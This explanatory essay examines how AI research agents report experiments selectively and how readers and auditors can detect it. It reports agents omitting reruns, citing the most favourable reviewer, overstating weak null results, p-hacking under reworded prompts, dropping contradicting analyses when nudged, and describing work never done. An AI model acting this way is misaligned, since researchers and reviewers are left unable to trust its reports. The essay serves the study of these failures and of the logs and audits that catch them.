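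Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the review of the agents' records found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, then ruled them out using small datasets that they had written by hand or generated. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours. They presented the resulting negative findings as substantial, although the experiments were too small to support them.

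Weak negative results are almost the reverse of the email agent's 83.4%. If an agent compares two methods on 50 examples, a score of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points, so finding no difference doesn't rule out a five-point gain. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so either could have kept trying small datasets until one showed a positive effect.

One reviewer, David Africa, nevertheless suspected selection. Africa, who is also a co-author of the study, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Africa may be right even if the agents reported every experiment, because a complete record doesn't show whether an agent would have built a different dataset or run a different comparison if its early results had been different (the problem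 of forking paths).

The agents were less even-handed with reviews than with experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get feedback on their drafts from a second agent and several automatic review tools. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. According to R&D World, the agents gave that tool too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Citing the most favorable of several reviews is selection on results, even if the agents ran and reported their experiments honestly.

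### Why the findings differ

The task probably explains part of the difference. InnovationEval's agents had a target score to beat, and a lucky rerun raised their own score. The agents in the shadow evaluations had a research question to answer. A negative answer could count as a finding, and there was no single score that a rerun could improve. These agents responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing results. One could test this explanation by giving the same agent the same project twice, once with a target score and once without.

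The choice of model is a weaker explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol left all of its reruns out of its InnovationEval write-up. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with the Ultra version of that model and OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This run reproduced nearly all the failures they had seen with Opus 4.8, and their list of five recurring failures doesn't include hiding experiments.

The samples are also too small for the two studies' results to conflict. If agents hid runs in half of all projects, a review of two projects would find hidden runs in neither a quarter of the time and in both a quarter of the time. With 95% confidence, none out of two is compatible with any rate up to 78%, and two out of two with any rate above 22%. These figures treat the projects as random draws from one population, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is larger. The two studies show that current agents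 can report selectively and that they don't always do so, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

A much larger experiment somewhat supports the more favourable view. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 studies by AI agents that worked for 12 weeks across a group of laboratories and exchanged critiques in chat rooms. Many of the studies were about machine learning, including the post-training of language models. Researchers who analysed the studies found that the agents often retracted mistaken claims in public before publication and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' studies scored higher on experimental rigour and on how well their claims matched their evidence.

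Equal attention to positive and negative findings is a good sign, but an agent that tries 40 configurations can give equal attention to both by reporting one success and one failure, leaving the other 38 unreported. The agents also worked in front of their peers, who could ask for scripts and challenge a claim, whereas the InnovationEval agents worked in a sandbox. The same study found that when evaluation relied only on the text of a paper, agents frequently overstated null findings, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. Honest reporting of a negative result requires saying how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

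The wording of instructions also affects what agents report. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which two coding agents analysed data from published political-science studies that had found little or no effect. Under ordinary instructions the agents' estimates were stable, and when a prompt openly asked them to search for a significant result, they refused. But when the prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents tried many analyses and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the study design left more choices open. An agent's refusal to p-hack on request is therefore weak evidence that it won't do so when the request is worded differently, for example as the common machine-learning request to "find the best configuration".

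### Scaffold, model and write-up

These cases have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another. Some of the selection is built into the scaffold. Many research systems run a loop in which the model proposes a change, the program scores it, and the change is kept if the score improves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps or discards versions of a coding agent according to their scores on programming benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch has an agent edit the training code of a small language model over many automatically scored trials. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that successful changes in autoresearch included changes to the random seed. A loop that selects only on scores cannot distinguish a lucky seed from a better method.

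It is possible to work out how many false improvements such a loop will collect. Suppose it scores the baseline once and then tries $k$ changes that do nothing, keeping each one that beats the best score so far. Any of the first $j$ scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the $j$th sets a new record with probability $1/j$. The expected number of false improvements is

$$\sum_{j=2}^{k+1} \frac{1}{j},$$

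which is about 3.3 for 40 changes and 4.2 for 100, however large the noise is. A paper based on the 100 trials could list four improvements with a measured gain for each. The model that wrote it might never have decided which runs to keep, and a more honest model in the same loop would collect just as many.

The models in InnovationEval chose on their own to repeat their training runs, and they wrote down why. Better scaffolding can limit this, as Prime Intellect's fixed seeds do, but an agent that writes its own training code can usually find something else to vary.

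Both causes contribute in the swap experiment, since the scaffold supplies the test scores and the reward function determines how much they count. Luo and colleagues' design could separate the two if someone showed the same five candidates to a newer model in the same scaffold. If the reversed scores no longer changed the pick, the old model was part of the problem. Removing the test scores from the reward function's input would end this bias with any model, but it would not stop an agent that computes test scores in its own script, as the email agent does.

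Failure to disclose is a separate fault from selection, since an agent can select runs and say so, or mislead readers without selecting anything. The undisclosed synthetic datasets may be an example of the latter. Inc. Russia describes a more serious example, a Carnegie Mellon University test in which nine recent models worked on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. About 114 of the 135 papers failed a research integrity check, mostly because the models described work they hadn't done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the model's own logs, and in 21 cases the model had narrowed the task without saying so.

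Those numbers warrant caution. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants, and it found more clean papers among its own, 11 of 15, than among any other contestant's. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Most of the faults were closer to fabrication than to selection. Still, if agents describe work that never took place, a sentence such as "we ran five seeds" does not establish the run count.

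The scaffold can also cause non-disclosure. If it passes only the winning experiment to the stage that writes the paper, the model at that stage has no record of the others to report. That explanation is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose own transcript contained the reruns. In both cases, it would help if the program that launches the training jobs counted them, along with the checkpoints the agent scored, and added the totals to the paper.

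## What a rerun can show and what logs add

A reader who doubts the email agent's 83.4% has a PDF and a script, and can check the number by running the script. It prints 83.4%. We call this a clean rerun, meaning that repeating the reported code, data and seed gives the reported number. A clean rerun is good evidence that the number is real, but not that the agent reported it without picking it from 40 runs.

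### Why a clean rerun is no evidence against selection

The argument has four steps:

1. The paper names the code, the data and the seed of the run it reports.
2. A rerun tests whether these three things together give the reported number.
3. They do, however many other runs the agent tried, because no other run affects the score once the code, data and seed are fixed.
4. A clean rerun is therefore equally likely whether or not the agent selected the run, so it is no evidence against selection.

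Bayes' rule gives the last step exactly:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{clean})}{\Pr(\text{not selected} \mid \text{clean})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{clean} \mid \text{selected})}{\Pr(\text{clean} \mid \text{not selected})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{selected})}{\Pr(\text{not selected})}.$$

Given the third step, the first fraction on the right equals 1, so the rerun doesn't change the odds. A reader who put the chance of selection at 30% before the rerun should still put it at 30% afterwards.

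The third step has a small exception. Scores vary slightly even between runs with the same seed, so an agent could train ten times on one seed and report the best result. A rerun would then tend to score slightly lower, but most readers would attribute such a small gap to the hardware.

Another objection to the fourth step is probably weaker for agents than for people. The objection is that careful researchers may tend both to release working code and to report all their runs, so a clean rerun would be a good sign about whoever wrote the paper. That link may hold for people because tidying code takes them time, but an agent can tidy its code in minutes, whatever it left out of the paper.

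A rerun that reproduces the reported number is evidence against faults other than selective reporting, such as an invented number, a typing error, a missing file or a setting that the paper doesn't mention. Even for these, a matching number isn't always enough. In *ReproBridge* (2026), language models tried to reproduce 1,029 results, and auditors then inspected how the models had obtained the matching numbers and rejected some of the matches. In one case, a substitution had produced running times within the accepted range and was visible only in the record of what the computer had executed.

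### What conferences ask for

Many computer science conferences check the code behind a paper through artifact evaluation, which Stoica (2026) defines as verifying that the released code, data, scripts and settings match the paper's description and can reproduce, or at least support, its main claims. Baek and Pradel (2026) report in *Artisan* that software engineering conferences have done this since a pilot in 2011. They describe one of its main goals, reproducibility, as a different team getting similar results from the same experimental setup, which is a clean rerun apart from the change of team.

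Papers that pass artifact evaluation receive badges. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, note that badge policies define each badge but give no executable criteria for awarding it. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, add that the badges for functional and reusable code certify only that the code can produce results, not that it produced the ones in the paper. An author could submit working code and report a number from a more favourable run.

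These checks set a low bar because most papers fall below it. Keita and Homan cite a survey of almost 750 machine-learning papers from four security conferences. Only 40% came with code or data, and only 44% of those packages ran, so about 18% of all the papers had a package that ran. It therefore makes sense to spend reviewers' time on getting the code to run.

Reproducibility checklists cover similar material. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) compares several. NeurIPS authors describe their experimental procedures and computing resources. Authors in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* state which figures and tables the code reproduces and any limits on data access. Authors at EuroSys, a systems conference, link each claim to an experiment and give the expected output. The email agent could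 truthfully provide all of this for the one run it reported.

Dong and colleagues also built a more thorough check, in which an AI agent audited 36 papers accepted at the conference STAI-X 2026. For each figure or table, the authors supplied a command to run, the expected output, an acceptable margin of error and an estimated run time. The agent then tested 133 results where it could. After human review, 20 issues in ten papers went back to the authors, including missing implementations, code that crashed and code that didn't match the paper. The authors revised or explained their work, and the reviewers closed all 20 issues, although full reproduction of some results remained unverified.

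The audit relies on authors to say what the agent should run, which is sensible when the aim is to find honest mistakes. Of the 85 checks that failed, 68 led to no request for changes, because a failed check may only mean that the data are private or that training takes too long. But an author who trained 40 models can supply the command for the best one, and Dong and colleagues describe no field where the author must give the number of runs behind a figure or table.

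Honest errors usually break a link between the paper and the code. For example, the paper gives one learning rate and the script uses another, or a table needs a file that the authors forgot to upload. Evaluators look for broken links, but selective reporting doesn't break any. Automated auditors will miss it too if they are held to the same standard. One test in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) is whether an automated auditor can tell if a reported result follows from its code, with re-execution supplying the correct answer. By that standard 83.4% is correct, and an auditor that flagged it would lose marks.

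### Four checks compared

A reader can change the seed, change the test data or ask for the logs instead of repeating the same run. The checks catch different things:

| Check | Choosing the best seed | Tuning on the test set | Leaving out failed configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code, data and seed | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| New seeds, same test set | Corrects the score, but can't prove selection | Misses it, because the configuration still suits the test set | Removes seed luck from the winner's score, but doesn't reveal the failures |
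| Same trained model, new test data | Removes luck with the test examples, but not the advantage of an unusually good model | Corrects the score | Removes test-set luck from the winner's score, but doesn't reveal the failures |
| Full logs | Show every seed's score | Show which test scores the agent saw before each choice | Show every configuration that ran, but not the tuning a baseline never got |

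Retraining with new seeds is much better at correcting a score than at showing whether the reported run was selected. Suppose a reader retrains the email agent's configuration with five new seeds and gets an average of 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds. The reported score is 1.3 points higher. If the agent had trained only once, the gap between its score and the average of five new ones would have a standard deviation of $0.6\sqrt{1 + 1/5}$, or 0.66 points. Chance alone would then put the agent's score at least 1.3 points above the new average about once in 42 tries, or about once in 66 with unlimited new seeds. The reader can now expect a score of about 82.1% from this configuration, but can't tell whether the agent selected its run or got lucky.

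New test data are harder to get, and small amounts give less precise scores. At an accuracy of about 82%, the score on 1,000 new emails has a standard error of 1.2 points, about the size of the 1.3-point gap in question. The reader would need well over 3,000 new emails for that gap to equal two standard errors.

Rerunning the paper's configuration with both new seeds and new data gives a fair estimate of its performance. The rerun can't reveal a dataset that the agent dropped, because people can't rerun an experiment they don't know about. It also doesn't show that the agent tried eight configurations to find one worth reporting.

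Complete logs make this retraining unnecessary for the seed problem. The email agent's log holds the test scores of all five seeds for the winning configuration, and averaging them takes a few seconds. The log is less useful for test-set tuning. It shows that the agent looked at test scores, but the reader needs new data to measure how much the agent's choices overfit that test set.

### An auditor with and without the logs

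Luo and colleagues, who found in their swapped-score test that test scores influence which experiment a system picks, also measured how much logs help an auditor. For each of four faults, they built a set of 200 projects by the same two research systems, half with the fault and half without. The faults were poor choice of benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics and post-hoc selection, their term for reporting only the runs with the best test results. The auditor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a yes-or-no verdict on each project after seeing either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

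| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy, post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Post-hoc selection detected | 32% | 67% |
| False alarms for post-hoc selection | 25% | 27% |

With only the papers, the auditor was about as accurate as a coin toss. When it also had the logs, it found twice as many cases of selective reporting and raised about the same number of false alarms.

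Luo and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-7}$ for the improvement on every fault. The accuracies for post-hoc selection don't support so small a value, since Fisher's exact test comparing 107 with 140 correct verdicts out of 200 gives about 0.001. That is still strong evidence, and the rise in detection from 32 to 67 cases out of 100 is stronger evidence.

One better reason to be careful with the 67% is that Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand, including data leakage and metric misuse, and edited the logs to match. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises during a project. Another reason is that the auditor's instructions best fit extreme cases of selection. Three of the four rules concern runs that did well on the test set but poorly in training or validation, and only the fourth has the auditor search the logs for other runs. The email agent's winner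 had a respectable validation score, so the auditor would catch it only by following the fourth rule.

Other details suggest an auditor could do better. The published prompt for post-hoc selection ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently because of a copying error. If the auditor received that wording, it may have answered the wrong question in some cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model now.

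Half of the projects in the experiment had the fault, but a conference may receive far fewer papers with selected results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions select. The auditor flags 67 of them. It also flags 27% of the other 900, which is 243 papers. Only 67 of the 310 flags are right, or about 22%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of papers select, the auditor detects a share $d$ of them and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

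$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With the paper alone, about 12% of flags would be right, barely above the 10% that a reviewer would get by picking papers at random. If half of all papers reported selectively, as in the experiment, 71% of the flags would be right. For half the flags to be right when 10% of papers report selectively, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 7%.

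A conference that rejected papers on these flags would wrongly reject almost four papers for every one it correctly rejected. The auditor is more useful for deciding which logs people should read. Reviewers would read 310 logs instead of 1,000 and could find 67 of the 100 cases. About 5% of the 690 papers without a flag would still contain selectively reported results.

Some of the work doesn't need a language model. If every run logs its score in the same format, a short program can count the scores and compare the total with the number the paper reports. Deciding which runs were serious attempts and which were tests of the code requires judgement.

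The format matters for language models too. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the same auditor checked 50 claims from each of three research agents. It was less accurate on claims from the two rival agents, one of which had left an unstructured folder of logs, code, data and figures. The developers of the agent that did best made the comparison, but an auditor plausibly makes more mistakes when it has to work out which file belongs to which experiment.

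### Tracing a number to its run

A Carnegie Mellon test of nine models on 15 open problems shows how seldom agents leave a usable record. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a scientific paper, its code and data, and a follow-up question from one of the original scientists. The agent had to submit a new paper with its code and logs. The instructions listed the required records from the start and stated that every number in the new paper had to match a log entry.

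In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. Lee and colleagues had asked for records such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, a training log for each seed, and a record of the work attempted. A reader would use these to look for selective reporting. Of the 114 submissions that failed the integrity check, 90 had a mismatch between paper and code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 23 used held-out data during development.

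These counts depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found misattributed numbers in the same submissions, and these made up about four in five of the unsupported numbers. Some agents had reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the baseline's score as the new method's. Others had reported a number as an average over several seeds when the files showed that it came from a single seed. If that seed happens to be the best one, the mistake has the same effect as choosing it on purpose, and the paper also wrongly claims the safeguard of averaging.

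A search for the number alone doesn't find these errors. Because the misattributed numbers are real, a program that only tests whether a value appears somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the label of the matching result. It has no language model in it and works like this:

1. It takes a number from the paper, along with the surrounding text or the row, column and caption of its table.
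2. It searches the results files for values that round to that number. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes.
3. It scores each match by the words they share. If $C$ is the set of words around the number and $E$ the set in the label of the result, the score is
$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$
4. It repeats the search with ten nearby values as decoys. It certifies the number only if the best match scores at least 0.12 and beats every decoy.

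Suppose the email agent's paper contains the sentence "Delayed weighting reaches a test accuracy of 83.42% on emails." Without minor words, the context has six: delayed, weighting, reaches, test, accuracy and emails. The label in the results file also has six: delayed, weighting, config6, seed1, test and accuracy. They share four of the eight distinct words, so the score is $4/\sqrt{8 \times 6}$, or 0.58. The decoys span 83.32 to 83.52, and few if any other runs are likely to have scored in that range. The checker would correctly certify the number because the run did score 83.42%, and the other 39 runs would not affect the verdict.

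If the paper rounds the score to 83.4%, the decoys are further apart, from 82.4 to 84.4. Some would probably match other runs of the same method, whose labels fit the sentence just as well, so the checker would not certify the score. The cause would be the many similar results in the file, and the same thing would happen if the paper had reported all 40 runs.

On the hand-labelled numbers, the checker was right on 78 of the 85 it certified, or 92%. In papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the rules were final, it was right on 27 of 29. But it certified only about 23% of the results in those papers, and more than half of the rest turned out to be traceable when a person checked. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check the number by hand, but it doesn't mean the number is false.

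Claude Opus 5.5, given the same matches as the human labellers, recognised almost all of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. On numbers not used to tune either method, the two agreed on 52, of which 51 were traceable. Running both methods would settle many numbers and leave a person to check the rest.

Across 99 of the benchmark's papers, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in an average paper by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in one by GPT-5.6 Sol. For the other seven agents, the figure was between 8% and 17%. GPT-5.6 Sol still left its reruns out of its InnovationEval paper, so an agent can keep good records of the numbers it reports and omit other runs.

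The original judge had criteria for selective reporting and found failures in only 5% of cases. The agents may rarely have reported selectively, particularly since about half of the 15 problems were exploratory and had no single score to maximise. But the judge could only find runs that had left a trace, and almost every submission lacked some of the required records.

### Runs missing from the log

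Luo and colleagues recommend that conferences require logs and code with every paper written by an AI system. They acknowledge that their method may miss faults that never appear in the logs. A run can also go missing by accident. If a training script saves its scores to the same file each time, every run overwrites the one before. After 40 runs, the folder contains one result, as if the agent had trained only once.

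*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log that an agent can add to but not edit. Each result, draft and claim gets its own entry, with links to whatever it came from. When the agent rejects a candidate, the log records that too, so negative results and failed replications don't disappear. Standard logging tools record every call to a model or a program but don't connect a sentence in the agent's paper to the result behind it. The proposed log is a design, not a tested system, and it works only if the agent's software records every event.

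An agent's check of its own records can miss the same runs that the records omit. In one project from *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. Its completeness check took the list of experiments from the same script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing. To find missing runs, someone has to compare the log with a list from another source.

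Keita and Homan propose that an independent service keep that list. A program observes each run and reports it to the service when it ends, including failed and interrupted runs. The service signs the record with a key that the author doesn't hold, so later changes are detectable. The record includes how many runs took place and how many the author kept. Keita and Homan have built such a tool and want conferences to require this kind of record, so they have a stake in the idea. They acknowledge that the tool can't count runs made entirely outside the program.

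Shared computing clusters often already keep a similar record. The scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines, typically logs who submitted each job, when it started and ended, how many GPUs it used and whether it failed. Operators need this information to allocate the machines and charge for their use. An agent with an ordinary user account normally can't edit the log, and crashed jobs stay in it along with successful ones.

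The number of jobs can be misleading, because an agent may reserve one machine for a week and train every model inside a single job. Total computing time is harder to disguise. If one email run takes 15 minutes on one GPU and the scheduler shows that the project used ten GPU-hours, the 9.75 GPU-hours left after the reported run would be enough for 39 more. The agent might also have spent that time on debugging, or on a larger number of runs that it stopped early, so the total is only a rough guide to the number of runs. Still, a paper that reports both one run and ten GPU-hours gives readers a reason to ask how the rest of the time was used, which the email agent's paper does not.

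The scheduler's record doesn't include scores, so it can't show which run was best or how many checkpoints the agent evaluated in each run. If a separate program holds the test labels, it can count how often the agent scored a model on them. The agent's log is the best source for why the agent made each choice.

All of these records can miss work done elsewhere. A user might run the same project ten times, keep the folder with the best result and delete the other nine. The log in that folder would be complete and accurate, but the agent that wrote it would have had no information about the other attempts. A scheduler's records would show all ten if they ran under one account on one cluster, but not if some ran on a rented machine.

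Small gaps in a log have little effect on a correction for luck, because the expected inflation grows slowly with the number of runs. If the agent's log lists 28 runs and the scheduler's record implies 40, the expected inflation rises from about 1.21 to 1.30 points when $s$ is 0.6. If the log lists only four of the 40, a reader who relies on it would correct by 0.62 points, less than half of the 1.30 needed.

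## What p-curve can and cannot detect in agents' results

P-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in 2014, requires only an agent's papers, so a reader can use it even if the agent's logs are missing. The reader takes one p-value from each of many studies, keeps those below 0.05 and looks at how they are distributed. The method can suggest whether a set of papers contains real effects, but it can't show that the results in a particular paper were selectively reported.

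P-curve relies on how valid p-values are distributed. If a method does nothing, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The values below 0.05 are therefore also spread evenly, with 20% below 0.01, 20% between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. If the method works, small p-values are more common. When the true gain is twice its standard error, a one-sided test is significant 64% of the time. Of those significant p-values, 58% lie below 0.01 and only 6% between 0.04 and 0.05.

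Some p-hacking produces a third shape, a curve that rises toward p = 0.05. A researcher who gets p = 0.07 might drop an outlier, then add a control variable, and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05. Small changes like these usually move p only a little, so many reported values end up just under 0.05. Users of p-curve therefore read a falling curve as evidence of a real effect, a flat one as a sign of no effect, and a rising one as a sign of p-hacking.

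### Stopping at the first success or reporting the smallest p-value

Whether that reading is right depends on how the search ends. Suppose an agent runs independent tests of useless configurations, one after another, and reports the first p-value below 0.05. Because the configurations are useless, p-values reported this way are spread evenly below 0.05, and the curve is flat. A reader would correctly see no sign of a real effect. But the curve would look the same if many honest agents had each tested one useless method and released only the significant results.

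If the tests are correlated, the p-curve rises toward 0.05. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) derives the curve for a researcher who runs a second test only when the first isn't significant. By its formula, if neither test has a real effect to detect and the two test statistics have a correlation of 0.75, 17% of the significant p-values fall below 0.01 and 22% fall between 0.04 and 0.05. A reader would need many papers to notice such a slight slope.

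Now suppose the agent runs all $k$ independent tests of useless configurations and reports the smallest p-value. The smallest exceeds $p$ only if all $k$ values do, which has probability $(1-p)^k$. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{smallest} \le p) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With 20 tests, the smallest p-value is below 0.05 with probability 64.2% and below 0.01 with probability 18.2%. So 28% of the agent's significant results (18.2/64.2) lie below 0.01 and, by the same method, 13% lie between 0.04 and 0.05.

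| Significant p-value | No effect, one test or first success | True gain of two standard errors, one test | Smallest of 20, no effect | Smallest of 100, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 20% | 58% | 28% | 64% |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 20% | 17% | 23% | 23% |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 20% | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 20% | 8% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 20% | 6% | 13% | 1% |

When an agent reports only the smallest of 20 p-values, the share of its significant results with p below 0.01 is about the same as for a single test of a gain worth 0.6 standard errors. When it reports the smallest of 100, the share is about the same as for a gain of 2.2 standard errors. An agent that picks from more p-values therefore appears to have found a larger effect.

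An agent that stops at its first significant result, with a limit of 20 tests, also gets one in 64% of projects. The two agents differ only in which result they report, but p-curve is a useful warning about one and falsely reassuring about the other.

Ulrich and Miller raised this objection to p-curve in 2015, for the case in which every true effect is zero. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021), in *Detecting p-hacking*, extended it to real effects. If the honest curve has density $g(p)$ and cumulative distribution $G(p)$, reporting the smallest of $k$ independent p-values gives the density

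$$k\,(1-G(p))^{k-1}\,g(p).$$

Whenever $g$ falls as $p$ grows, this density falls too. A test that checks only for a rising curve therefore can't detect this kind of search, no matter how many papers it includes.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson replied in 2015 that researchers very rarely report only their smallest p-value. They also proposed a second test, which uses only p-values below 0.025, to guard against researchers who keep searching after they reach 0.05. This test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it when each reported p-value is the smallest of 20 and there is no real effect. About 62% of the significant values then lie below 0.025, where a flat curve would have 50%. Among the values below 0.025, 56% lie in the lower half. With about 110 significant results, a reader who counts the values on each side of the midpoint would wrongly infer a real effect from the full curve four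 times in five. The narrower test would need about 430 results below 0.025 for the same error rate.

The reply is reasonable for people, who have little reason to continue once they have a publishable result, but it is weaker for agents. The email agent completed all 40 runs and took the maximum, which requires one line of code. A loop that keeps the best score so far does the same automatically.

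P-curve's inventors have also defended it against a critique built on extreme examples, one of which combined six p-values below 1 in 750 trillion with a seventh of 0.0499997. On their blog, Data Colada, they ask how often p-curve goes wrong in ways that matter, whether any other tool does better, and whether people would draw better conclusions by ignoring selective reporting altogether. Those are the right questions to ask about agents' results too, but reporting the best of 20 runs isn't extreme for an agent.

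### Limits on an honest curve

For many common tests, as Elliott and colleagues proved in 2021, an honest curve never rises, whatever mix of true effects the studies contain. Their more useful result for agents is a limit on how high the curve can go. Consider a one-sided test with a true effect of $h$ standard errors, and let $z$ be the test statistic that corresponds to $p$. The density of the p-value is

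$$\exp\left(hz - \frac{h^2}{2}\right),$$

which is largest when $h = z$, where it equals $\exp(z^2/2)$. A set of studies with different effects gives an average of such densities, and an average can't exceed the limit either.

The same argument, applied to one interval, shows that at most 4.2% of all p-values from honest one-sided tests can fall between 0.04 and 0.05. For an agent testing useless methods, the share is 8.4% if it reports the smallest of 20 p-values and 12.8% if it stops at the first success within 20 tests. Both practices can therefore be detected from this limit, even though the first produces a falling p-curve and the second a flat one.

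These percentages include p-values that aren't significant, so the reader also needs the agent's unsuccessful papers. They also assume that every paper involved a search, in which case a reader with about 190 papers would have an 80% chance of detecting the excess from the smallest-of-20 rule. If half the papers involved a search and half were single honest tests of useless methods, the share between 0.04 and 0.05 would be 4.7%, barely above the limit, and the reader would need more than 12,000 papers for the same chance.

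Tests that use the whole curve do better than a count in one interval, but not always by much. In their 2024 paper, Elliott and colleagues simulated sets of 5,000 p-values in which no effect was real and half the researchers p-hacked. They tried tests for a rising curve, for a jump at 0.05 and for values above the limits. These are the shares of simulated sets in which their best overall test detected a problem, when its false-alarm rate was meant to be 5%:

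| What researchers could vary | Stop at first success | Report the smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three control variables to include | 70% | 4.5% |
| Which of three instruments to use | 95% | 14% |
| How to group the data when computing standard errors | 22% | 4% |

When researchers tried different control variables or standard errors and reported the smallest p-value, the test's detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate. Fisher's test, which early p-curve studies used, had essentially no power against any of these kinds of p-hacking. The binomial test, also popular, compares the numbers of p-values in two narrow intervals just below 0.05. It detected the control-variable search that stops at the first significant result only 8% of the time, because that search rarely creates an isolated cluster of p-values just below the threshold.

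The simulations are a hard test in one respect, because three control variables allow only eight regressions. Their results are similar because they use the same data. The limits are easier to break when researchers have more options, and an agent that trains 40 models with different seeds has many nearly independent chances to do so.

The detection rate also rose above 99% when Elliott and colleagues made significant results ten times as likely to be published. But the test can't distinguish p-hacking from publication bias. Even if an agent reports every run honestly, the curve can break the same limits if its user releases only the successful papers.

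### An analysis of 651 papers by agents

The economist Scott Cunningham looked for p-hacking in papers that agents had written without human guidance. He collected all 651 papers from the APE project, which *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes as an open platform for autonomous policy evaluation developed by the Social Catalyst Lab. Each paper estimates the effect of a policy or programme from real data. Cunningham sent every manuscript to OpenAI for analysis, according to the opening of the original post, reprinted in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026).

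The post claimed on 27 March 2026 to have found p-hacking, but Cunningham withdrew the claim three days later, according to *Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' guide to his newsletter. He had found too many results with a t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) of 2, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. He had calculated the t-statistics from the rounded numbers in the papers' tables, and after a reader's question he realised that the rounding had created the excess.

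If a table gives an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, dividing them gives a t-statistic of exactly 2. But the unrounded estimate could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025 and the standard error anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true t-statistic could be anything from 1 to 5. Small rounded numbers often have simple ratios, and 2 is one of the most common. When Cunningham dropped the results at exactly 2, his bunching ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 would mean no bunching.

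The corrected analysis therefore shows no sign that these agents stopped as soon as they passed the threshold. It doesn't rule out that they ran many analyses and reported only the smallest p-value, because doing so leaves no spike at the threshold.

Economists had already argued over rounding in papers written by people. *Methods matter*, by Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, found more p-hacking in studies that use instrumental variables, and to a lesser extent difference-in-differences, than in randomised trials. An instrumental-variable study estimates an effect using an outside influence on its cause, and a difference-in-differences study compares changes over time in affected and unaffected groups. An earlier version of the paper estimated that almost 25% of marginally significant claims in instrumental-variable papers were misleading.

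A 2022 comment by Kranz and Pütz adjusted the data for rounding and reproduced the results, except for what Brodeur and colleagues called their "shakiest finding". According to Personal Learnings, the evidence of p-hacking in difference-in-differences studies disappeared after the adjustment. Most of the agents' papers used difference-in-differences, so the most comparable human studies don't show clear bunching either.

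Cunningham found more direct evidence of searching in logs. In a separate experiment, he asked 300 Claude agents to estimate how the minimum wage affects employment and nudged some of them towards a particular answer. Claude Code keeps a file recording its work on a project, including work it abandoned, he explains on his site causalinf. According to Personal Learnings, those files showed that nudged agents had quietly dropped analyses that contradicted the suggested answer. Such a file could also show whether an agent stopped at its first success or compared everything it had tried, which a researcher using p-curve has to guess from the shape of the curve.

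### Obstacles in machine learning

The economics papers at least reported standard errors. Many machine-learning tables give only scores, so there are few p-values to collect.

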